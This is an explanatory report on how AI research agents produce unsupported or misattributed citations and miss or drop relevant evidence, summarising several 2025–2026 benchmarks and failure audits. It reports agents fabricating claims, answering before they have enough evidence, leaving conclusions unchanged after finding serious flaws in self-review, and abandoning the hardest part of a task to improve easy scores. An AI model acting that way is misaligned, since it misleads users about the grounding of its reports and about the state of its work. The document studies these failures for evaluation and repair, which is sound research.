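# Unsupported claims and missed evidence in the work of AI research agents

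## Research agents and what a grounded answer requires

An AI research agent is a system that takes a question, searches the web or a collection of documents over many steps, and writes a report with citations. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which both writes text and sends commands to search software. Companies usually sell these systems under the name "deep research". According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch announcement for one of the best-known products, the agent draws on hundreds of online sources and does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours.

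Some statements in the reports have no support in the sources, and some evidence that bears on the question is missing from the reports. Because of these omissions, a report's conclusion can be wrong even when every sentence is correct. Readers have a fair chance of catching an unsupported statement because they can check the cited page, but missing evidence has no citation for them to check.

### How a research agent works

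*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the process to two tools and a command to stop. The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract of the page). The fetch tool takes an address and returns the full text of the page. The agent moves between searching and fetching until it stops, then writes the report.

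Suppose a user asks whether a four-day working week reduces sick leave. The agent first plans to find out which trials exist, how they counted absences, and whether any effect lasted. It searches for trials, gets ten snippets, and opens three of the pages. One mentions a council pilot that was not in the plan, so the agent adds a new query. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientific work, describes current systems as converging on this cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. A trajectory is the full record of one run (the agent's reasoning, its searches, the pages that came back and the final answer).

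In the invented run, the agent has seen seven of its ten results only as snippets. A snippet can easily cut off the sentence that qualifies or reverses it, and Yu and colleagues count reliance on snippets as an error in its own right. They also write the last step as a formula, $r = f_\theta(q, D)$, where $r$ is the report, $q$ the question, $D$ the pool of evidence, and $\theta$ the numbers inside the language model that were set by training. The report depends on $\theta$ as well as $D$ because the model can fill a gap in the evidence with something it picked up in training, and the prose will read just as smoothly.

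Many agents take notes between reading and writing. In *MuninAI* (2026), a framework that independent research groups can run on their own machines, the agent gathers roughly 100 candidate papers, picks 25 to 30 to read in full, and writes each note as a record with fixed fields: the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quote, the reference, and the part of the question it answers. Each note also records whether the agent saw the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. Evidence can still be lost at each of three steps: from quote to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. If the note omits a qualifier such as "among office staff", a writer working from the note cannot restore it.

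Larger systems split the work among several agents. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026), an orchestrator draws up the plan and issues tasks, each with a search query and a description of what to look for. Reader agents go through batches of documents in parallel and pull out relevant passages. An aggregator merges the passages for each task into a short report, the orchestrator checks what is still missing, and eventually a writer agent produces the long report. Each passage keeps an identifier for its source page from the reader through to the final reference list. By contrast, in the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), a lead agent collects findings from subagents, and a separate citation agent then goes through the report and the documents to work out where the citations belong.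 Both designs leave room for errors when findings pass between agents.

A team of agents can search more widely than a single agent. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation in 2025, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Such systems also used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat. On a different test, which involved finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use explained most of the variation in performance. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from searching and reading more.

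Language models were searching the web and answering from what they found before research agents became products. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to search, follow links and save quotations in a text-only browser, then answer from the saved quotations. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", people preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. By early 2023, several companies had public search engines that wrote cited answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four of them (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) on 1,450 queries. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The answers that seemed more helpful were often the ones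 with inaccurate citations. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of check with ALCE, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a statement follows from the passages it cites. On the Reddit questions, the best models they tested, of the ChatGPT and GPT-4 generation, lacked complete support about half the time. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) lists ALCE as the most widely adopted framework for evaluating such text.

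### Claims and support

A claim is a statement in a report that someone can check on its own, and it is often smaller than a sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", which contains two claims and might have a citation for each. They still counted whole sentences, as Gao and colleagues did for most of their questions. Newer tools tend to split sentences into separate claims.

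A source supports a claim if someone who read only that source could conclude that the claim holds. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual test. A claim passes if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to this source, [claim]". In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The passage supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it never states his age.

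A source can support a claim that requires some inference, but how much inference to allow is a matter of judgment. Rashkin and colleagues list a hard case in which a text gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions. Two careful checkers could reasonably disagree about whether the text supports the claim.

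An unsupported claim can be a fabrication, which nothing the agent retrieved supports, or a misattribution, which the cited source does not support although another retrieved source may. To separate the two, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, first compare the claim with the documents it cites. If those documents don't support it, they search everything the agent retrieved during the run. If they find support there, they record a misattribution. Otherwise they record a fabrication, even if the claim has a citation.

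A fabrication, in this sense, is a claim that nobody can trace to the evidence. The term doesn't imply intent, and the claim may be true, as when a model adds a correct fact from its training. A fabricated claim needs a new search or should be deleted, whereas a misattributed one may only need the right citation.

The distinction is harder to draw for numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI agents that run their own experiments, so the sources were the agents' result files, not web pages. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five did exist in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call them misattributed, but under Zhan and colleagues' rule many would count as fabrications,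 because no file supports the whole statement. The four-in-five figure may not carry over to agents that read the web, but it is probably still true for them that finding a number in a source does not prove that the source supports the claim.

### Four questions that readers merge

Suppose the invented report states that sick days fell by a third in the council pilot. A reader could ask whether the claim is true, whether any source supports it, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the agent considered the relevant evidence, including any pilots where sick days did not fall. People tend to treat a citation as an answer to all four questions.

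A claim can be true without support from its source, or faithful to an unreliable source and false. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues present this as a failure and note that the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factuality out of their test and suggest measuring source quality separately. Most research in this area still measures support because, as Nakano and colleagues explain, checking a claim against a given set of sources is much easier than establishing whether it is true, and checkers agree more often.

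The same label on published scores can mean different things. In Anthropic's rubric (a list of points for scoring an answer), "factual accuracy" means that claims match the sources, so it measures support. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that draws its tasks from users of Perplexity's research agent, uses the term for whether a report correctly states points that domain experts specified in advance, which is much closer to truth.

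*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two grids per answer to separate support by any source from support by the cited source. Both grids have a row for each statement and a column for each source. One marks which sources the statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. A citation is wrong if it has no matching mark in the support grid. The grids also show when a source supports a statement that doesn't cite it, in which case the evidence exists but the citation does not lead the reader to it.

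Neither grid can reveal evidence that the agent never retrieved or mentioned. *DeepTRACE* partly addresses this problem by counting answers to debate questions that contain statements on only one side. In 2025 that was true of 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% from Copilot's. Every statement in such an answer could still have a flawless citation. One-sidedness is a rough proxy for missed evidence, though, since nearly all the good evidence on some questions supports one side. Nakano and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that their training method rewarded a model for cherry-picking references that human raters would find convincing.

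### Three scores and a worked example

Two scores describe the citations in a report, and a third describes the evidence behind it:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims needing a citation that their cited sources support}}{\text{all claims needing a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support the claim they accompany}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{evidence coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant sources or facts that the agent found and used}}{\text{all relevant sources or facts}}$$

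Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". When a statement had several citations, they judged recall on all the citations together. For example, if one page says that cycling helps the heart and another says that it lowers cholesterol, the two pages jointly support a statement that says both, and both citations also count towards precision.

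Now let the invented report on the four-day week contain 10 claims that need citations. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Five sources are relevant to the question, and the report draws on two. Citation recall is 6/10, or 60%. Citation precision is 6/8, or 75%. Evidence coverage is 2/5, or 40%. Small changes to the report push these scores in very different directions:

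| Version of the report | Claims needing a citation | Supporting citations | Citation recall | Citation precision | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 of 8 | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| The four unsupported claims deleted | 6 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| All five sources used, most citations swapped | 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Every claim cites all five sources, one of which supports it | 10 | 10 of 50 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

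Deleting the weak claims leaves a report with perfect citations that still ignores three of the five relevant sources. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in a real experiment, where they used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. Citation scores were almost perfect, but correctness was low because the answer covered so little. The version with swapped citations has the opposite fault, because the agent read the relevant sources but most of its links lead to the wrong page. Coverage is the hardest of the three measures to calculate outside an invented example, because someone first has to establish what the relevant evidence is.

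Scores for real systems diverge similarly on *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of 100 research tasks. Experienced specialists in 22 fields wrote the tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. For the report-quality score, RACE, a language model grades each report alongside a reference report for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. A score of 50 means the two reports scored equally well.

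RACE scores reports without testing whether their citations support their claims. Du and colleagues clean up the citation formatting before the judge model reads a report, and they score citations separately. In their 2025 results, Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research led on RACE with 48.88, against 42.25 for Perplexity Deep Research. That lead deserves some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge and Gemini's research agent wrote the reference reports. On citations, Perplexity did better, with 90% supporting their claims against 81% for Gemini. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten systems had produced on these tasks in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The same Gemini agent had the highest share of links that were dead and had no archived trace of ever having existed, at 13.3%.

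A high RACE score also doesn't guarantee good coverage. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which builds on the same tasks, argues that a score for the final report alone does not adequately reflect how well an agent searches and reasons. RACE judges a report's comprehensiveness against another agent's report, so if both missed the same council pilot, the score might not drop at all.

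## Searches that end before the relevant evidence is found

The evidence a report covers depends first on what the agent's search finds. If the agent in the four-day-week example never opens the evaluation of the council pilot, the report will omit the pilot, however carefully the agent writes. A search ends when the agent decides it has enough evidence or runs out of steps, and in either case the report may look complete.

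### How a search falls short

The agent's queries may be too narrow. If it searches only for "four-day week sick leave", it could miss an evaluation that uses the words "shorter working week" and "absence rates". It may also never open an obvious source, such as the national statistics office's figures on sickness absence, because no search result linked to them.

Early commitment to one answer is harder to spot. Suppose the agent soon finds a well-publicized trial in which sick leave fell, then spends its remaining searches confirming that trial's details. The record will contain many searches, but few of them could have found a trial with the opposite result.

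The agent can also drop a condition in the question. A user might ask about sick leave a year after the change and get a figure for the first six months. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the question asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because a cube is never the sum of two positive cubes. The research model OpenResearcher wrote in its opening reasoning that 1729 is not a cube and so could not be the answer, but after a long search it answered 1729.

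Agents sometimes give up after one failed lookup or treat the failure as a finding. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on keeping software documentation up to date. Some agents searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the maintainers had left it out on purpose, although an accidental gap would have produced the same result. An empty web search may likewise mean that no study exists, that the query used the wrong words, or that the study is behind a paywall.

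Liu, Silva and colleagues audited 1,267 documentation edits made by AI agents. In 30.1% of them, the agent stopped searching at the first page that seemed worth editing and missed other pages that the change affected. In 33.1%, it never inspected the decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 27.3%, it settled too early on a narrow reading of the task. One edit could have several of these faults. The agents worked on a closed set of files without web access, so the rates may not apply to web research.

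Run length had no clear relationship with any of these causes. Agents put hardly any more effort into harder items (rank correlation about 0.03). An agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time drafting and polishing, so a long run isn't good evidence of a thorough search.

### Root causes in 1,243 failed runs

The most detailed evidence on where searches go wrong comes from SearchAuditBench, a collection of failed runs that Liang and colleagues built. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on five sets of hard questions with short, checkable answers. Some were large general models, such as GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and others were smaller models specialized for research. All eight had the same search and fetch tools.

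Of the 3,288 runs that ended with a gradable answer, 1,674 were wrong. Annotators kept the 1,243 in which they could identify the decisive mistake from the record alone. In each one they marked the critical step, which is the earliest decision that established the failure. Correcting that decision would have left the right answer within reach. They then assigned a single root cause:

| Root cause | What the agent did | Share of failed runs | Critical step in the last third of the run |
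|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Chose, compared, discarded or updated candidate answers badly | 27.2% | 38.8% |
| Search coverage gap | Never searched for or opened the decisive evidence | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% | 66.0% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a snippet, a title or a weak source without checking it | 16.5% | 45.4% |
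| Entity–relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% | 49.6% |
| Unsupported answer | Guessed or answered from memory, with no more specific cause | 3.0% | 91.9% |

Across all causes, 45.9% of the critical errors came in the last third of the run. Coverage gaps tend to arise earlier, at a median of 40% of the way through, and constraint neglect later, at a median of 84%. This is probably because an agent sets the direction of its search near the start and relaxes the conditions near the end, when it has to commit to an answer. After the critical error, the agents made another 16.7 tool calls on average without fixing it.

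Liang and colleagues classify only 22.8% of failures as coverage gaps, which probably underestimates how often a search ended without the evidence it needed. They conclude from this figure that most failures are not retrieval failures. In a quarter of all failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved, so failing to use retrieved evidence is clearly a large problem.

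One reason is that the annotators treated stopping early as a symptom and recorded the mistake behind it. If an agent settled on a candidate that matched only half the clues, they labeled the run candidate mismanagement, although the early choice may also have cut the search short. In almost two-thirds of the candidate mismanagement runs, the correct answer never appeared word for word in the retrieved text. Some of those answers may have been worded differently or needed a calculation, but in at least some of these runs the agent very likely hadn't found the evidence.

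The annotators discarded 431 wrong runs for reasons such as flawed questions or several equally serious errors. They also discarded runs in which the agent never got the decisive evidence because the search tool returned nothing or the pages would not load. Excluding these runs makes sense in a study of agents' decisions, but a user would still have received an answer without that evidence.

Another limit is that the collection contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an agent makes the same mistake and still gets the right answer. Only one annotator labeled each case, so it is unknown how often two annotators would have chosen the same cause. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested likely errors and labels before the annotators labeled each case. They could overrule it, but its suggestions may have influenced them.

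Coverage gaps made up a smaller share of failures for agents that searched more. The share was 29–33% for the models that made the fewest tool calls and 16–19% for those that made the most, with a correlation of −0.88 across the eight models. Liang and colleagues take this to mean that extra searching doesn't remove failures but shifts them to later steps, where agents mishandle candidates and neglect conditions. The shares can't establish that, because if extra searching prevented many coverage gaps and left every other error as common as before, the other errors would still make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

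### Missing evidence in longer work

A question with one short answer often depends on a single piece of evidence, whereas a research report needs many. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out whole research projects. They built 100 tasks, most of them from recent scientific papers. The agent received the state of knowledge and an unresolved problem, but not the published result, and had to search the literature, run computations and write up its findings. Eight combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools) each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

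Experts drew up a list of 45 failure patterns from these runs, and a judging agent then checked the full record of every run for each one. It found thin search coverage in 54.9% of the runs. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 22.8% in SearchAuditBench, because Fei and colleagues counted thin coverage wherever it occurred, even alongside other failures, while SearchAuditBench allows only one cause per run. The judging agent agreed fairly well overall with expert labels on 50 runs (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.75), but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of patterns that includes thin coverage, because it takes more judgment to identify.

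In the most common pattern, present in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work during self-review but left the conclusion unchanged. In principle, software around the model could block the report until the agent deals with the flaw. A search that ends too early is harder to catch this way because, as Fei and colleagues point out, if the agent never considers a second hypothesis, the record contains none to compare with the first.

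In one of their cases, an agent gave up on the most important part of its task. It had to recover unknown physical parameters in six problems, and its score was the average over all six. A fluid-flow problem was pulling the average down with a score of −12.1, and the agent noted in its log that this problem was the dominant one. After one unsuccessful attempt to improve that score, the agent concluded that it lacked the data to do better. It spent the rest of its effort on a problem where it had already beaten the reference result, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. The average rose only from −2.03 to −1.96. This was a computational task, but a literature search can fail in the same way if the agent tries once to open the crucial trial, fails, and then collects more detail on the trials it already has.

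The omissions are more ordinary when agents answer everyday and professional questions. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in August 2026 on 203 tasks in Chinese and English, covering matters such as company research, government data and financial markets. Each task has a rubric of about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol met 63.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and Claude Opus 5 met 56.1%. The other ten agents scored below 50%.

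Many reports covered the broad topic fluently but left out a company, number, date or source that the user had asked for. When a question set an earlier cutoff date, some agents would sometimes report current figures, which didn't answer the question even if they were accurate and properly cited. This was particularly noticeable in a model called Hy4 Preview.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked the user a clarifying question before doing the research. Nobody was there to reply, so the run could end without a report. This failure is partly a product of the test, because asking can be sensible when a user is present. Wang, Jin and colleagues describe all these failures but don't report how often they occurred.

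Agents that took more steps generally scored higher on LifeSearch, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across the 12 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps per task, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, which scored 37.1%. Claude Opus 5 and Hy4 Preview both averaged about 40 steps, but their scores differed by more than six points. Better models may tend to search for longer, so the correlation can't show how much any one agent would gain from extra steps.

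### Answering before the evidence suffices

In discussing why agents stop too soon, *DOGBENCH* cites a finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning (here, training that rewards the model for correct final answers) answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. The figure appears in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SeekBench, but it conflicts with that paper's own tables.

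Shao and colleagues examined 28,493 agent runs on seven sets of factual questions. All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, either as released or after further training. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each set of search results was sufficient and whether it was clear. An answer counted as overconfident if the agent gave it before finding a set of results that was both sufficient and clear.

The tables show overconfident answers in 35.3% of runs by agents trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 63.1% for the original model. Among the trained agents, the rate ranges from 22.6% for Search-R1 to 46.1% for DeepResearcher. The 76.5% figure appears only in an appendix passage about the timing of answers, with no calculation. That passage also describes the trained agents as slightly better than the original model, which makes little sense if their rate is 76.5% and the original model's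 is 63.1%. The 76.5% may measure something else, but 35.3% is the figure to use until someone explains the discrepancy.

Even the 35.3% figure depends on how the judging worked. The instructions to GPT-4.1-mini contained the agent's latest search query and the results, but not the original question. If a question takes two lookups, the evidence could count as good after the first one, which would make the true rate of premature answers higher. The judging also counts an answer from sufficient but slightly unclear results as overconfident, which would make the true rate lower.

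The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. Some of that gap is probably due to harder questions, where both good evidence and the right answer are difficult to find. When a search returned poor results, agents recovered fastest by refining the query or asking a follow-up question, while repeating the same query hardly helped. The agents used small models from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the 2026 studies show that much stronger models still stop searching too soon.

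### Diagnosing and repairing a failed run

One response to an incomplete search is to find the step where it went wrong and resume from there. SearchAuditor, the system that Liang and colleagues built alongside their collection, starts with three audits of the same failed run. One model carries out all three under different instructions:

- The holistic audit reads the whole run and gives a diagnosis directly.
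- The backward constraint audit splits the question into its conditions and looks for any that the record doesn't support. It traces each of these back to the earliest decision where the agent committed itself without checking.
- The forward timeline audit first works out what the question requires, then goes through the agent's decisions in order until it reaches the earliest one that set up the failure.

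If the agent used a six-month figure to answer a question about sick leave after a year, the backward audit would find no support for "after a year" and look for the step where the agent accepted that figure. The forward audit would work forward from the start of the run toward the same step. An adjudicator then reads the three reports and the original messages around each suspected step, but doesn't have to follow the majority. Once it has settled on a step and a cause, a final stage writes repair instructions, such as which source to open or which condition to recheck, without stating the answer.

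SearchAuditor's diagnoses are often wrong. With GPT-5.5, it found the exact critical step in 44.9% of the 1,243 runs. It gave a correct cause, an acceptable step and a fully adequate repair in 32.3%, compared with 26.6% for the best alternative method. The separate perspectives seem to help, since replacing the two specialized audits with more copies of the holistic one lowered the overall score from 31.7% to 27.3% on a sample of 300 runs.

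Liang and colleagues then tested whether the repairs helped agents recover on LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions about recently published facts. For each wrong answer, they kept the run up to the diagnosed step, added the repair instructions as a user message, and let the agent continue. They also tried a fresh run, and a generic hint to reconsider, inserted at the step SearchAuditor had identified.

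| What happened after a wrong answer | Kimi-K2.6, correct overall | Quest-35B, correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original run) | 34.0% | 9.0% |
| Generic hint at the diagnosed step | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| Fresh run from the beginning | 40.0% | 13.4% |
| SearchAuditor repair | 45.1% | 18.2% |

Kimi-K2.6's accuracy rose by 11 points, but a second attempt with no guidance would have raised it by six, so the repair itself added about five points, or 17 questions. Poor guidance can be worse than none, as when repairs from a simpler auditor, which made a single pass over the run, brought Kimi-K2.6 to only 36.7%. Liang and colleagues suggest that resuming a run carries over the reasoning that led to the failure, which a fresh run avoids.

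Users are unlikely to see 45.1% in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which runs to repair and told the auditor that each run had failed. A user who asks about recent facts usually doesn't know which answers are wrong. The researchers also didn't apply repairs to correct runs, where a mistaken diagnosis could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Deciding when to stop

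A stopping rule acts earlier, while the agent is still searching. *RIVO* (2026), a method for redirecting research agents, distinguishes whether the evidence already supports every essential part of the answer from whether, if it doesn't, the current direction of search is still productive. Agents can easily confuse these two judgments. A single failed tool call doesn't justify changing direction when the broader search still looks promising. If the council's evaluation is behind a paywall, for example, the agent could look for another copy before turning to a different trial. However, *RIVO* uses the known correct answer to define sufficient evidence, and an agent in actual use has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing that answer.

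Some requirements are explicit enough for a program to check. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method called Certify for questions that combine several facts. For example, to say which of two trials began first, an agent needs both starting dates. An agent that relies on a general impression that the evidence looks good can easily overlook a missing date. Certify records that the answer requires both dates, permits an answer only when the evidence states both, and otherwise names the missing date as the next thing to search for.

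On three sets of such questions, Certify was more accurate at deciding whether to answer than the search agents and sufficiency judges it was compared with, which ran in their default configurations. Given the same evidence, it only matched the judgment of a fast commercial model, but it needed no extra model call. It is less clear how such a rule would work for an open question. Answering "Which trial began first?" requires two dates, but nobody can say in advance how many trials a good report on sick leave has to include.

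A sufficiency gate lets the agent decide whether it has enough evidence but requires a specific reason to continue searching. H-Search, a system introduced in *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has such a gate. After selecting useful documents from a round of results, the agent must judge whether the evidence is sufficient before it can do anything else. It may continue only if it names a concrete missing fact or document, or writes a query that targets the gap. For example, it could continue if it named "sick-leave figures for the second year of the council pilot", but the search would end if it asked only for "more evidence on sick leave".

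The gate therefore does more to prevent endless searching than to prevent early stopping. An agent that has never heard of the council pilot cannot name it as a gap, so under the rule it should finish. Other instructions in H-Search guard against early stopping. The agent must search separately for each named item in a comparison question, and must make at least one follow-up search in other questions that need several linked facts. These minimums are useful, but they don't define when an open-ended search is complete.

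Wang, Wang and colleagues tested H-Search with the model Qwen3.6-27B on five sets of questions that agents could answer from Wikipedia. They measured recall, the share of the reference documents that the agent selected. Before any training, recall averaged 76.3%, and it fell to 74.0% when they removed the rules that limit the agent's actions at each stage. The gate is only one of those rules, so its own effect is unknown, but the result gives little reason to think it is large.

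Removing the organized record of the search had a much greater effect, reducing recall to 46.7%. This record lists the agent's plan, the documents it has found, read and selected, and the queries it has tried. An agent may need to keep track of what it has found before it can judge what is missing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained the model to make better decisions during a search, including when to stop. They used two copies of it, a teacher and a student. At each step, the teacher received extra information: how many of the reference documents the agent had found, which visible documents were relevant, and whether it was safe to finish. The student received only the information an agent would normally have. Training moved the student's choice of each next word closer to the teacher's. After training on 5,000 questions, the student ran without the teacher or the extra information.

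Average recall rose from 76.3% to 79.8%. It rose from 65.5% to 71.4% in a lighter version that allowed at most eight rounds and no extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning reached 77.6% in the full version. These gains can't be credited to better stopping alone, because the teacher's extra information also helped with choosing documents. The tests didn't measure whether final answers improved or whether the method works on the open web.

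The SeekBench results show more directly how training affects when agents stop, although these agents were smaller and their training rewarded correct answers, not good stopping decisions. Reinforcement learning cut the share of runs with overconfident answers from 63.1% to 35.3%, but raised the share in which the agent found good evidence and gave no answer from 3.0% to 8.5%. Search-R1 answered too soon least often, but it was also the agent that most often failed to answer after finding good evidence, in 18.7% of its runs.

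## Evidence that is retrieved but not used

An agent can retrieve the right evidence and still leave it out of the report. In the four-day-week example, the agent might retrieve the council's evaluation, and even open it, but still rely entirely on news articles about other trials. The report would look the same if no search had returned the evaluation, but the two failures need different fixes, because more searching won't help an agent that already has the evidence.

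### Papers that agents find and then drop

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases for scientific literature in *ScholarCatalyst*. They asked 184 researchers who had led 207 recent computer science projects which earlier papers had helped their project or could have. Agents then received a research question as it stood before the project's main findings and had to find the papers the researchers had named. They searched a collection of about 191,000 papers, using only work that existed before the project.

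About half of the credited papers never appeared in an agent's search results. The first search, which used the question as written, produced about two-thirds of the credited papers that an agent saw, and follow-up searches added few.

Other papers came up in a search but didn't make the agent's final ranking. One question concerned the theory behind chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model found two of the four credited papers with its first search, in first and fifth place, and found one of them again with its second. The agent made 20 more calls, then left both papers out of its ranking.

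It is harder to say how common this is. Of the credited papers among the search software's top 100 results for each question, an agent using GPT-4.1 kept 57% in its own top 20, and the o3 agent kept 48%. The agents didn't see all 100 results, so they may never have found some of the papers missing from their rankings. The top 100 contained 70% of all credited papers, whereas the GPT-4.1 agent's searches returned only 46%, and its final top 20 contained 41%. It may therefore have dropped as few as one in nine of the credited papers it saw. The true loss could be larger, because Kim and colleagues filled short rankings with other search results, which may have restored some credited papers that the agent hadn't chosen.

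Another test measured how well models choose papers once they have been found. For each of 50 broad research questions, a model ranked 20 candidate papers, including the credited ones. Claude Fable 5.1 put 60% of the credited papers in its top five, although it may have seen the finished projects in training. GPT-4.1 put 38% there. With 160 candidates, the figures fell to 47% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 29% for GPT-4.1.

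Some of these misses are understandable, because the other candidates were on closely related topics and the researchers judged with hindsight which papers had been useful. In a small comparison on one project, coauthors identified only 43–60% of the papers the first author had chosen.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, express the division between finding and using evidence as a product:

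$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If an agent retrieves sufficient evidence for 80% of questions and uses it properly in 60% of those cases, it answers 48% of questions correctly. Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 60%. This calculation leaves out questions that a model answers correctly from memory.

In a pilot experiment, Lu and colleagues put the necessary evidence into the model's input and surrounded it with varying amounts of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the irrelevant text increased, and failed retrieval can't explain the drop because the evidence was always present. They then trained a component to pick out the relevant passages and discard the rest. With this filter, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of factual questions rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the gain for a current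 one could be much smaller.

On some tasks, though, agents fail to find so much of the evidence that failing to use what they do find hardly matters. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that experts cited on a topic, and the best of seven agents found 20.92% of them.

### Four kinds of error in DeepHalluBench

A ranked list of papers doesn't show what happens to evidence in a written report. Zhan and colleagues, whose rule for separating fabrication from misattribution appeared earlier, audited whole trajectories. They built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions, and ran six research agents on it: the commercial products of Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source agent from Salesforce. They sort errors, which they call hallucinations, into four types:

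- **Grounding** errors are claims that the agent fabricates or misattributes.
- **Noise-induced** errors occur when the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it, as with the council's evaluation.
- **Intent** errors concern the question. The agent takes an action that deviates from it, or never addresses one of its conditions, such as "a year after the change".
- **Propagation** errors are actions that look reasonable but build on an earlier error. If the agent invents a second council pilot, a search for that pilot's results is a propagation error.

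Software scores a run by splitting the question into conditions, the plans into single actions and the text into single claims, then checking each piece. The claim checker was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test based on Wikipedia, and 87.3% on a scientific fact-checking test.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (0 to 1) | Actions that deviated | Conditions neglected | Actions built on errors |
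|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

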